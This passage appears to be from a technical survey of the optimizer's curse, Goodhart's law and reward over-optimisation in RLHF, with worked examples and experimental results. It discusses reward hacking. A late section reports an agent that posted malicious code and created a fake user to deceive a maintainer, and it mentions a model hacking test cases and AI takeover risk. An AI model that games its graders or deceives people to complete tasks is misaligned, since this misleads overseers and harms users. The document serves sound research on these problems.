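and the rest is disappointment. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, tested a version of this model on language models that rewrite their own instructions. In each round a model proposed four new versions, scored them on a small set of test questions and kept the best one if it beat the current version. This isn't RLHF, but it selects on a noisy score in the same way, and 600 further questions gave a good measure of the true gain. In the first round, the versions selected on 16 questions overstated their gain by 9.1 percentage points on average, and the model predicted 9.0. With 256 questions the overstatement was 0.1 points, against a prediction of 1.3. The agreement holds only on average. In one setting with 16 questions the overstatement was 12.9 points and the prediction 7.0.

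### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, a probability distribution for the true values that the decision-maker holds before seeing the estimates. If true values are normally distributed with mean m and variance s², and the error has variance e², Bayes' rule gives the corrected estimate

m + h · (V − m).

The correction moves every estimate towards the prior mean, noisier ones further. In the best-of-10 example, m is 0 and h is one half, so the winning score of 2.18 becomes 1.09, which is the winner's average true utility.

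The corrected estimate of an option is its average true value given everything the decision-maker has seen. The choice depends only on that information, so the average true value of the chosen option equals its corrected estimate, and expected disappointment is zero. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) adds a proof that choosing by corrected estimates gives at least as much true value, on average, as choosing by raw ones.

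The value of h does not depend on the number of options. The winner of a thousand gets the same proportional correction as the winner of ten, or as a response that nobody selected. *A Note Concerning a Selection “Paradox” of Dawid’s* (Senn, 2008) illustrates this with simulated drug trials in which the noise had four times the variance of the true effects, so that h = 0.2. Senn took 500 drugs at random and another 500 that had each come top in a group of ten, and estimated what proportion of a drug's measured effect was real. The estimates were 0.19 for the random drugs and 0.20 for the winners, a difference due to chance. A larger field does raise the winner's score, so the same proportional correction is larger in absolute terms.

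When all the options have the same prior and the same amount of noise, shrinkage cannot change their order. In the best-of-10 example, it corrects the developer's forecast of the chosen response's value, but the developer still picks the same response and has the same regret of 0.45.

Unequal noise in the estimates can change the decision. A reader's comment on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*, an online essay about Smith and Winkler's paper, describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with a number. The first box's label is exact and reads 50. The other nine boxes each hold 45 coins, but each label is the true number plus the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die, and these labels run from 36 to 60. Someone who takes the box marked 60 has a disappointment of 15 coins, because it holds 45, and a regret of 5, because the first box holds 50.

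A careful chooser could avoid this by estimating a prior from the labels. The nine noisy labels average 48.6, with a variance of about 72. The dice account for 66.5 of that variance, which leaves about 5 for real differences between boxes, so h is about 0.07. The label of 60 then shrinks to 48.6 + 0.07 × 11.4, or about 49.4, and the chooser picks the box marked 50 instead.

### Responses that annotators rarely compared

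Reward models have this kind of unequal noise because annotators compare some types of response far more often than others. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, reduce the problem to three responses, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. Annotators compare A with B 1,000 times but A with C only once. The formula for the standard error of a fitted difference gives about 0.07 for A and B, and more than 2 for A and C.

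If anything, the second figure understates the problem. Under the Bradley–Terry model, C has a 27% chance of winning its only comparison with A. If C wins, raising its reward always makes that result more probable, so the best fit puts C infinitely far above A. A policy that maximises the score then always chooses C, with a regret of 1, even though a thousand comparisons have measured A's advantage over B almost perfectly.

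In practice, developers stop training the reward model early, often after a single pass through the data, so no score reaches infinity. Zhu and colleagues show why this helps. If all rewards start equal, one step of training gives each response a reward proportional to its wins minus its losses. In a typical dataset of this kind, A would have about 461 more wins than losses, while C could have at most one more, so A ranks first. Stopping early therefore acts like shrinkage, because the reward for a response with few comparisons can't move far from its starting value.

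Zhu and colleagues' method, iterative data smoothing, lets training continue for longer. After each pass, it replaces every recorded choice with a mixture of that choice and the model's current prediction. For a pair with many comparisons, the rewards settle before the labels have changed much. For a rare pair, the label drifts towards an even split before the rewards have moved, so the two responses keep similar rewards. In a test with a larger reward model in place of true utility, policies trained on ordinary reward models began to get worse within a few thousand steps, while those trained on smoothed ones kept improving. They attribute the problem to the variance of the preference data but accept that bias, which smoothing does not correct, may contribute.

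### Where does the prior come from?

All these corrections require an assumption, made before seeing the data, about which rewards are plausible, and the choice of response can depend on it. Suppose C has won its only comparison with A, and the developer gives each response's reward a normal prior with mean 0. If the prior's standard deviation is 1, C's corrected reward is about 0.2 above A's, so the developer still picks C. If the standard deviation is 0.5, C's corrected reward is about 0.3 below A's, so the developer picks A. The single comparison of A with C isn't enough to determine which prior is right.

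The proof that shrinkage removes disappointment assumes that the true values follow the prior. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that the guarantee fails when they do not. People who know little tend to choose a wide prior to be safe, but a wide prior shrinks the estimates very little, so most of the curse remains. Ben-Haim raises the same difficulty by asking where the probability distributions are supposed to come from, and turns to methods that look for decisions robust to error without assigning probabilities to that error.

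Even a prior with the right spread can mislead if it treats related options as unrelated. In another of Senn's examples, one drug has a measured effect of 3 and 99 others average 1. If the drugs are unrelated, the corrected estimate for the first is 2. If they are all variants of one compound with the same true effect, it is about 1. The two priors are identical for any single drug and differ only in how closely the drugs' true effects are related. Senn calls this a "disturbing dependence of inference on prior specification". The same problem arises with reward models, because responses to the same prompt are usually variations on a few themes.

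Hu and Tang estimated the prior from pilot runs, which showed how much a typical rewrite changed a model's true accuracy. After the first round, most rewrites made it worse. If the true effects have mean μ and standard deviation s, and the measurement errors are independent with standard deviation e, the optimal rule under Bayes' theorem is to accept a rewrite only if its measured gain exceeds −μ · e² / s². For example, if rewrites lower accuracy by 2 points on average, s is 2 points and e is 4, a rewrite has to score more than 8 points above the current version. This rule is optimal for one decision with a known prior, but over whole runs it did not beat keeping whichever version scored higher. Each run reused the same test questions in every round, which the theory does not allow for.

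Smith and Winkler call their method "disciplined skepticism", which seems fair. Taking the scores at face value also amounts to choosing a prior, one so wide that it makes no correction. A rough prior will usually be better, but its output should not be treated as an unbiased estimate.

A developer with a second, independent set of estimates can forecast the value of a choice without a prior. If the developer chooses with one set and predicts the value of the choice with the other, the errors that influenced the choice do not affect the prediction, which is therefore unbiased. However, each set uses only part of the data, and the choice itself does not improve, since only the first set affects it.

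The second set must also be unbiased, which is a strong requirement when a model produces it. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) notes that a model may be highly accurate on its training data and still lead an optimiser to a policy whose predicted value is far above its true value. Many researchers check such a policy with another model fitted to held-out data. According to *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026), this check can still show false gains, even with data from a randomised trial, unless both models have the correct form and no regularisation (a penalty that keeps a model simple). For example, two reward models with the same blind spot would both overrate the same response.

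### The same bias in data-driven optimisation

The examples so far involve picking from a short list. Most decisions in operations research, like a policy in RLHF, have many continuously adjustable parts, such as the share of each asset in a portfolio. The curse applies to them for much the same reason. Suppose an analyst picks the decision x̂ with the lowest average cost on n past observations. The truly best decision, x°, can't cost less than x̂ on these data. On average over possible datasets, the cost of x° on the data equals its true cost, which is no higher than the true cost of x̂. So the cost the analyst sees for x̂ is, on average, no higher than its true cost, and usually lower.

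Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2023), in *Optimizer's Information Criterion*, work out how large this optimistic bias is. When the analyst minimises average cost directly and without constraints, it is approximately

(1/n) · Tr( I⁻¹ J ).

Here I measures how sharply the expected cost curves around the best decision, J measures how much the slope of the cost varies from one observation to the next, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the resulting matrix. The bias is large when single observations shift the decision strongly in different directions and the expected cost is nearly flat around the best decision.

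The simplest case is predicting a quantity with a single number, judged by squared error. The sample mean minimises this error on the data. If the quantity has a variance of 1, then I = 2 and J = 4, and the formula gives a bias of 2/n. With ten observations, the average squared error is 0.9 on the data and 1.1 on new observations, a difference of 0.2, as predicted. The bias shrinks with more data and grows with more adjustable parameters. For example, predicting 40 independent quantities at once multiplies it by 40.

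An analyst can estimate I and J from the same data, calculate the bias and add it back to the apparent cost. The result is the Optimizer's Information Criterion, which generalises the criterion Hirotugu Akaike introduced in the 1970s for comparing statistical models. The usual alternative is cross-validation, which repeatedly sets part of the data aside, finds the best decision on the rest and tests it on the part set aside. With five parts, each decision uses only 80% of the data, so the method overestimates costs. Setting aside one observation at a time avoids this but requires solving the problem again for each of the n observations.

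Iyengar and colleagues compared these methods on the task of choosing how cautious to make a portfolio of 40 assets, given 100 observations. The plain average understated the true cost, and five-fold cross-validation overstated it. The new criterion followed the true cost closely enough to find the best level of caution.

The formula does not carry over directly to RLHF. It needs a known cost function that the analyst can evaluate at each observation, which human comparisons do not provide. It also requires the expected cost to have a well-defined curvature in every direction, which is unlikely for a network with billions of parameters, where many parameter combinations give the same output. When the analyst fits a model by one criterion and then optimises another, as in RLHF, the correction can in general have either sign, so the bias is not always optimistic.

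## When more optimisation lowers true utility

The optimizer's curse makes the winning score too high but does not by itself lower true utility, so over-optimisation needs a further explanation, usually Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once people rely on them for control. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak version of the law, in which pushing the measure further does nothing for the real goal, from a strong version, in which it harms that goal.

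David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant sorted the causes into four variants, each with a counterpart in RLHF. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) summarises the four variants.

| Variant | What goes wrong | Example in RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The proxy is the goal plus error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for error | The best-scoring of 100 responses owes part of its score to luck |
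| Extremal | A relationship that holds in ordinary cases changes at extreme values | Annotators preferred the fuller of two short answers, and training produces answers far longer than any they saw |
| Causal | Proxy and goal go together, but raising the proxy does not raise the goal | People who know a subject sound sure of it, but a model trained to sound sure is no more often right |
| Adversarial | Someone with other aims manipulates the proxy | A company's staff vote for answers that praise its products on a site that supplies comparison data |

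The regressional variant of Goodhart's law is the optimizer's curse again. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest to beat, since Bayesian methods can correct for it. The extremal variant is harder to anticipate, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

### The argument step by step

The case for expecting over-optimisation in RLHF has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The proxy reward has errors.
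2. Optimisation moves probability towards responses whose errors are positive.
3. Beyond some point, the average error rises by more than the average proxy reward.
4. True utility therefore falls.

The conclusion follows by arithmetic, because average proxy reward is average true utility plus average error. If the proxy reward rises by 2 and the error rises by 3, utility falls by 1. The premises need more scrutiny. Every learned reward has errors, but they can be harmless. For example, a reward model that halves every difference in utility still ranks all responses correctly. Because it underrates the best responses, training against it moves towards negative errors, contrary to the second premise.

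Most of the dispute concerns the third premise. For the exact solution to the KL-penalised problem, a short calculation shows when it holds. Differentiating the average utility of π* with respect to 1/β gives, for a single prompt,

rate of change of E[ r* ] = Cov( r̂, r* ) = Var( r* ) + Cov( r*, error ),

where the variance and covariances describe the responses that the current policy gives. Stronger optimisation lowers utility exactly when the higher-scoring of these responses tend to be the worse ones. Large errors are not enough for this. The overrated responses also have to be bad, to a degree that outweighs the natural spread in utility.

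### A worked example with three responses

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a small example in which more optimisation lowers true utility. Each response has a true probability of being acceptable and a spurious score for a feature that annotators rewarded but that has no value in use. The proxy reward is 0.6 times the true probability plus 0.4 times the spurious score.

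| Response | Chance under π₀ | Acceptability | Spurious score | Proxy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 49% | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 |
| Fair | 49% | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 |
| Rare | 2% | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 |

The rare response is the worst of the three but has the highest proxy reward. Gans calculates the starting average acceptability, 0.743, and its limit as β approaches zero, 0.4. The exact solution also gives the values in between.

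| β | Good | Fair | Rare | Average proxy reward | Average acceptability | KL from π₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 49.0% | 49.0% | 2.0% | 0.552 | 0.743 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 77.1% | 19.0% | 3.8% | 0.594 | 0.824 | 0.20 |
| 0.035 | 91.7% | 1.7% | 6.6% | 0.619 | 0.862 | 0.60 |
| 0.01 | 76.8% | 0.0% | 23.2% | 0.625 | 0.784 | 0.91 |
| 0.005 | 31.0% | 0.0% | 69.0% | 0.634 | 0.555 | 2.30 |
| 0.002 | 0.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 0.640 | 0.401 | 3.90 |

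As β falls, acceptability rises, peaks near β = 0.035 and then collapses. A difference in score matters only once β is about as small as the difference. The good response beats the fair one by 0.14, so moderate training already replaces fair responses with good ones, and acceptability rises. The rare response beats the good one by only 0.02, so it gains little until β is close to 0.02. By then hardly any fair responses are left, and further training replaces good responses with bad ones.

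From the peak to the last row, the average proxy reward rises by 0.02 while acceptability falls by more than half. A developer watching only the proxy would see slow, steady progress throughout.

The collapse depends on which response has the highest proxy reward. If the rare response's spurious score were 0.9 instead of 1.0, its proxy reward would be 0.60. The good response would then rank first, and acceptability would approach 0.9 as β fell. The errors would be nearly as large as before, but they would do no harm in the limit.

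### Errors with heavy tails

Whether errors outgrow utility can depend on how often very large errors occur. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors with heavy-tailed ones. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any exponential e^(−at), with a > 0, as t grows. For example, normally distributed errors are light-tailed, while errors that exceed t with probability 1/t³ are heavy-tailed.

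Kwa and colleagues prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of utility, average true utility under a KL penalty grows without limit as β approaches zero, as long as utility itself has no upper bound. This happens because the exact solution multiplies each response's probability by exp( r̂ / β ), which splits into exp( r* / β ) times exp( error / β ). If the two factors are independent under π₀, the second doesn't affect how the policy reweights utility, so true utility is the same as if the developer had trained on r* directly with the same β. In this case the first two premises hold and the third fails.

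Heavy tails remove the guarantee. The proof constructs a policy that behaves almost exactly like π₀ but gives responses with errors above some huge threshold t slightly more often, with total probability c/t. These responses add at least about c to the average proxy reward, because each has an error of at least t. The cost in KL divergence is roughly

(c / t) · log( 1 / P( error > t ) ).

For a heavy-tailed error the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the policy's KL divergence from π₀ goes to zero as t increases. Suppose the chance of exceeding t is 1/t³ and c is 10. With t = 1,000, the policy gives an extreme response 1% of the time and the divergence is 0.15. With t = 100,000, it does so 0.01% of the time and the divergence is 0.002. The proxy reward rises by at least 10 in both cases. If the chance of exceeding t were e^(−t), the same gain would require a divergence of about 10 at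 either threshold.

A policy this close to π₀ has almost the same true utility as π₀, provided that utility is light-tailed. Kwa and colleagues use the term catastrophic Goodhart for this outcome, in which the proxy reward is arbitrarily high but utility is no better than before training. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's terms, this is the weak law, because the gain disappears but the policy does not become worse than π₀. Training need not produce such a policy, since many other families of policies also achieve a high objective, and the training dynamics determine which one it reaches.

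The same contrast appears when a developer keeps only responses whose score exceeds a threshold. Suppose utility is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error is independent of it. One column below uses an error with the same distribution as utility, and the other uses an error that exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for t above 1.

| Score threshold | Average utility with normal error | Average utility with heavy-tailed error |
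|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 5.1 | 0.3 |
| 30 | 15.0 | 0.1 |

When the error in the learned reward has a heavy tail, moderate selection for high scores raises true utility, but extreme selection undoes the gain. A response that scores 30 is almost always an ordinary response with one enormous error in its score.

Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and a smaller one based on Pythia 1.4B, to find out which case applies in practice. Each model scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and Starling also scored 16,000 sequences written by the chat model Llama 2 7B. Most of the rewards looked roughly normal, though Starling's on random text were ambiguous. They also searched for sequences that Starling would overrate. The best one scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for ordinary responses. It was so improbable that giving it 1% of the time would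 produce a KL divergence of 13.35, while raising the average reward by about 0.02.

This is decent evidence that catastrophic Goodhart was not a danger for those two models. However, the tests measured the tail of the reward, and a light-tailed reward suggests but does not prove that the errors are light-tailed too. A stronger search might also find more extreme sequences. Developers can rule out heavy tails by capping the reward, but the capped reward is then wrong where true values are extreme. A trading program with capped rewards, for example, would be penalised no more for a ruinous loss than for a smaller one that already reaches the cap.

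If errors are light-tailed, another cause has to explain the experiments in which Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI saw true utility fall. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and utility are dependent, and they show how little dependence it takes to lose the good result. Let utility be standard normal, and let only responses with utility between −1 and 1 have any error, averaging zero with a standard deviation of 2. Nearly all very high scores then come from this mediocre band, so average utility levels off however high the threshold. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but it should be 1, because the better responses in the band pass a high threshold far more often.)

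### Attributes that the proxy leaves out

Scarcity can make error and utility dependent. If a proxy ignores something people value, and that thing competes for resources with what the proxy rewards, raising the score takes resources away from it. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model this with a world described by several attributes, all of which people value. A constraint limits how much of them is possible at once, and the proxy covers only some.

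Their example is a system that recommends content and has four attributes: advertising revenue (A), quality of engagement (B), diversity of content (C) and community well-being (D). True utility is A + B + C + D. No attribute can fall below zero, and because users' attention is limited, the sum of the squares of the four attributes cannot exceed 100. Revenue and engagement are easier to measure, so the designers use A + B as the proxy. Suppose the system starts with little revenue and plenty of diversity and well-being.

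| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The first 8 points of proxy gain raise utility by 4 points, but the last 0.14 points lower it by almost 2. The third premise holds even though the proxy measures A and B without error, because optimisation first corrects one shortage and then creates another elsewhere.

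Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove when this must happen. Take any level of utility u and consider all the feasible states worth at least u. If this set is closed and bounded for every u, then pushing any fixed, incomplete proxy to its limit eventually brings utility below any level one cares to name, provided that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set is unbounded for some u, there is a proxy that the system can push to its limit while utility keeps returning to u or better. Diminishing returns are the main ingredient in a simpler sufficient condition: the utility gained per unit of resource spent on each attribute must fall towards zero as there is more of it. (Utility and the constraint must also be sums of separate terms, and no attribute may become almost free to increase.)

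With constant returns, more optimisation may not lower true utility. If utility is A + B and the constraint is A + B ≤ 10, moving everything into A leaves utility unchanged. Harm is also limited when the omitted attributes can't fall below a tolerable minimum.

The theorem's assumption that the proxy ignores an attribute completely is doubtful for RLHF, because annotators usually respond at least a little to most of what matters. The crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study did mark answers down for factual errors, though not by enough. In the recommendation example, maximising a proxy that gives C and D a fifth of their proper weight yields a utility of 16.6, which is well short of 20 but slightly better than the starting point. The theorem is therefore most worrying for what annotators cannot detect at all, such as an error that only an expert would catch.

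In the same model, a small enough increase in the proxy from any starting point is certain to raise utility if the proxy covers the attributes that currently yield the most utility per unit of resource, and if the system sacrifices other attributes only where this helps the proxy. At the start of the example, those high-yield attributes are A and B. When all four attributes are at 5, they are equally valuable at the margin, and the designers should stop optimising or change the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell conclude that people should update the objective as the world changes, and that the world should change slowly enough for them to keep up. In RLHF, the nearest equivalent is to collect fresh comparisons on the trained policy's responses and refit the reward model.

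### Correlation that breaks down

A developer might check that the proxy agrees well with true utility before using it. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) bases its definition of reward hacking on this check and how it can fail. It calls a reward function a reasonable proxy if it correlates positively with true reward (ρ > 0) on the behaviour of a base policy, such as π₀. The proxy is hackable if a policy that maximises it has lower true reward than the base policy.

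Among ordinary drivers, a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys, so speed is a sensible proxy for journey time. In a traffic simulation, a program rewarded for average speed controlled a few of the cars and learned to block the slip roads onto the motorway. Traffic already on the motorway then moved fast, while the cars behind the blockage waited indefinitely. Human drivers almost never block slip roads, so the correlation seen in their driving did not apply.

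A proxy can be hackable even when it correlates highly with true utility. In Gans's example, proxy reward and acceptability have a correlation of 0.88 under π₀, but the proxy is still hackable because a response that makes up 2% of the data barely affects the correlation. By the covariance formula above, a positive correlation within a prompt does guarantee that the first small step of training helps on that prompt. Correlation pooled over prompts can mislead, because an easy prompt may get high scores and high utility whatever the response, and the policy doesn't choose its prompts.

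Laidlaw and colleagues also prove how far a policy can safely move. Their bound uses the chi-squared divergence, which for one prompt is

χ²( π ‖ π₀ ) = Σ_y π(y | x)² / π₀(y | x) − 1.

Measure each reward in standard deviations from its mean under π₀. The proxy then equals ρ times the true reward, plus √(1 − ρ²) times a remainder that has mean zero and variance one and is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, changing the policy cannot raise the average of the remainder above √χ². Rearranging gives

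true gain ≥ (1 / ρ) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − ρ²) · χ² ) ).

The bound is tight for Gans's three responses. At β = 0.01, it guarantees an average acceptability of at least 0.78, and the actual figure is 0.784. At β = 0.005, it guarantees only 0.54, which is worse than not training, and the actual figure is 0.555. To use the bound, a developer needs a good estimate of ρ, which requires trustworthy judgements of true utility for a sample of π₀'s responses.

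The result suggests penalising chi-squared divergence instead of KL. The two differ most for responses that π₀ rarely gives. Raising the rare response from 2% to 99.9% produces a KL divergence of 3.9 and a chi-squared divergence of 49. Laidlaw and colleagues compared the penalties in an RLHF experiment that used a larger reward model in place of true utility. The base policy scored 16.37 on this model, and training without a penalty reduced the score to 9.16. The best KL penalty gave 16.81 and the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. Both penalties prevented the drop, and the difference between them is small compared with the variation between KL runs. The researchers did not train on the larger model directly to find the highest achievable score, because they found that a policy optimised hard enough could hack that model too.

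Multi-step tasks are harder to protect from over-optimisation. In a simulation of insulin dosing with a proxy that prioritised low cost, a policy could stay close to the usual dose at every step and still let glucose drift far outside the healthy range. Penalising changes from the base policy's individual doses left patients no better off than under that policy, while penalising changes from its combined distribution of glucose levels and doses improved their results by about a third. The two penalties differ for AI agents that take many actions in a row, but not for a chatbot that gives a single reply.

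### How far the argument reaches

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower expected true reward. The paper finds that when policies can mix responses in any proportion, almost no proxy qualifies, apart from trivial exceptions such as a reward that is the same for every response. Expected reward is linear in the response probabilities, so unless two rewards point in the same direction, some change in the mixture raises one and lowers the other. In Gans's example, moving one percentage point of probability from the good response to the rare one raises the proxy by 0.0002 and lowers acceptability by 0.005.

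This supports the argument less than it may appear to, because it shows only that a harmful change exists. Training need not make that change, and the first steps in Gans's example were beneficial. The definition also counts a proxy as hackable even when the policy that maximises it is close to the best possible one. Laidlaw and colleagues' definition is less strict, and *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its method of correcting a proxy rules out hacking under that definition. Skalse and colleagues also show that useful unhackable proxies always exist when the choice is among finitely many policies. A developer choosing between ten saved versions of a model needs a proxy that ranks those ten correctly, which is a far weaker requirement than being unhackable across all policies.

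Alex Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* questions the step from a flawed reward to a policy that exploits it. Turner argues that reward reinforces whatever produced the rewarded behaviour, and that it does not follow that the trained model will seek reward or that training will find the policy with the most of it. This is a fair limit on the second premise, because reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses that the policy actually gives. If the rare response had a probability of one in a million instead of 2%, 10,000 samples would miss it 99% of the time. But the argument still works if the model does not seek reward, as long as training reinforces overrated responses. Training can also approach an exploit gradually. A slightly flattering answer may score slightly better than a plain one, and each round of reinforcement then makes even more flattering answers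 likely enough to sample.

Developers also stop well short of maximising the proxy reward. In Gans's example, the trained policy is better than the original for every β above roughly 0.008, so a developer who stopped anywhere in that range would have gained from RLHF. RLHF can therefore succeed in practice even if further optimisation would eventually lower true utility. Knowing where to stop is difficult because the average proxy reward changes smoothly as true utility peaks. Only a separate measure of true utility can reveal the peak.

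### Christiano's warning

Paul Christiano, who helped to invent RLHF, gave the strongest version of the argument in lectures in Toronto in November 2026. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". The concern is that training rewards a model for scoring well, not for helping people, and that models are learning to game the grading as they become more capable. Christiano put the risk at about even if development continues as fast as possible, according to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026).

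Greater capability undermines the reassurances above. A strong model may be able to produce at will an exploit that a weak model would produce once in a million attempts, so we can no longer rely on exploits being rare. The exploits can also be worse, because a capable agent can deceive or interfere with its graders as well as write a misleading answer. Christiano's example was a Claude agent that the UK AI Security Institute was evaluating. It posted malicious code on GitHub to complete its task, then created a fake user to persuade the software's maintainer that the code was acceptable. The agent pursued its assigned objective by means nobody wanted, but the episode doesn't establish that reward training was the cause.

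The forecast needs premises that none of the theorems establish. The results on tails, omitted attributes and correlation concern average utility over a given set of responses, not whether a system will acquire lasting goals or how soon it could defeat human control. Interviewed in *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano expected better graders and fixes for reward hacking to help for the next few generations of models, but gave no current approach better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. Jan Leike, another of RLHF's early developers, is more optimistic. In his essay *Alignment is not solved*, he argues that the problem increasingly looks solvable, but acknowledges worrying signs in early models trained with heavy reinforcement learning, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's habit of hacking test cases. Much depends on whether graders can improve as fast as models get better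 at exploiting them.

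## What experiments show as training proceeds

Finding the peak in true utility requires measuring it many times during training. This is expensive with human judges, because successive policies differ only slightly and detecting each difference takes many judgements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judges with a large reward model, called the gold reward model. It labels the comparisons used to train a smaller proxy, and later scores the policies optimised against that proxy. Within the experiment, the gold score is the true utility by definition.

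### The founding experiment

All the models came from OpenAI's GPT-3 series, and the gold model was InstructGPT's reward model, with 6 billion parameters. Policies generated pairs of responses, and the one with the higher gold score was always labelled as preferred. The researchers kept 10,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons for testing and trained proxies with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains that the gold model is usually much larger than the proxy because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully.

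The researchers then optimised a policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy, using best-of-n and PPO. They normalised the gold score so that the starting policy averages 0 and the standard deviation is 1. One of the prompts was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Best-of-n with a small proxy gave these answers.

| Responses drawn | Subject of the winning answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
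|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

Best-of-n returned the right answer with ten draws, but wrong answers with more. The gold score for a single question changes abruptly like this. Averaged over many questions, the gold score rises smoothly to a peak and then falls, while the proxy score keeps rising.

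Gao and colleagues described the gold score as a function of d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For small changes, KL grows with the square of the change, so d behaves like a distance. The researchers arrived at two formulas by trial and error:

R(d) = d · (α − β · d) for best-of-n

R(d) = d · (α − β · log d) for reinforcement learning.

Here α controls the early gain and β the later loss (this β is not the KL penalty). The peak is where the slope is zero. The slope is α − 2βd for best-of-n and α − β − β log d for reinforcement learning.

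| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α / (2β) | e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α² / (4β) | β · e^(α/β − 1) |
| Distance at which the whole gain is gone | α / β | e^(α/β) |
| KL at that distance, relative to KL at the peak | 4 times | 7.4 times |

The score peaks at a distance of α/(2β), though a caption in the paper gives this value as the maximum score itself. Best-of-n moves past its peak very slowly, because the KL divergence for n draws is only log n − (n − 1)/n. If the peak came at 100 draws, the gain would disappear at about 5 million.

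The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then predicted the gold scores for up to 60,000. The formula for reinforcement learning is less reliable at the start of training, where it implies an infinite slope.

Independent, normally distributed errors in the reward model would leave the gold score lower than the proxy predicts, but would not make it fall. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the fall to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, as the policy's responses move away from the reward model's training data.

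### What moves the peak

With a larger proxy, the gold score peaks higher and later. In reinforcement learning, α was nearly the same for proxies of every size, while β fell as they grew. Small changes in β matter because it appears in an exponent. For example, if α is 1, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a KL of 7.4 to 20 and raises the gold score there from 1.36 to 1.79.

More data also helps, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, proxies of every size predicted the gold model's choices hardly better than chance. Training on the same data repeatedly barely helped. On a measure of prediction error where guessing scores 0.693, one pass through 2,000 comparisons gave 0.686 and four passes gave 0.684, but one pass through 8,000 gave 0.655.

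Policy size mattered less than one might expect. A policy with 6 billion parameters started with a higher gold score than the smaller one and gained less from training, but both reached their peak gold score at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same. The comparison covered only two policy sizes.

In experiments by Gao and colleagues, runs with a KL penalty had higher proxy scores at any given KL divergence than runs without one, but the same gold scores. The penalty only made the policy stop drifting sooner, which a developer could also achieve by ending training early. This is compatible with the experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues in which a KL penalty prevented a collapse, since stopping early might have prevented it too. Gao and colleagues warn that their result may depend heavily on the training settings.

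KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods. Reinforcement learning reaches a given proxy score at a much larger KL divergence than best-of-n does, partly because it changes the policy in ways that affect neither the proxy score nor the gold score. The two methods look much more alike when compared at equal proxy scores, although reinforcement learning eventually reaches a higher gold score.

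### An earlier check with human judges

Two years earlier, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues had seen the same rise and fall with real people in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). They used RLHF to train models to summarise Reddit posts. With the method in its ordinary form, labellers preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to human-written ones 61% of the time. Summaries from a model ten times larger, trained only on example summaries, were preferred 43% of the time.

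The researchers then trained a series of policies against an early version of their reward model, varying the KL penalty to make the optimisation stronger or weaker. Labellers compared the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but with stronger optimisation the labellers' approval fell increasingly far below what the reward model predicted, and eventually the summaries got worse as their scores rose.

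Careless labelling probably doesn't explain this. The researchers had trained the labellers and kept checking their work. The labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with each other (73%).

### Training directly on preferences

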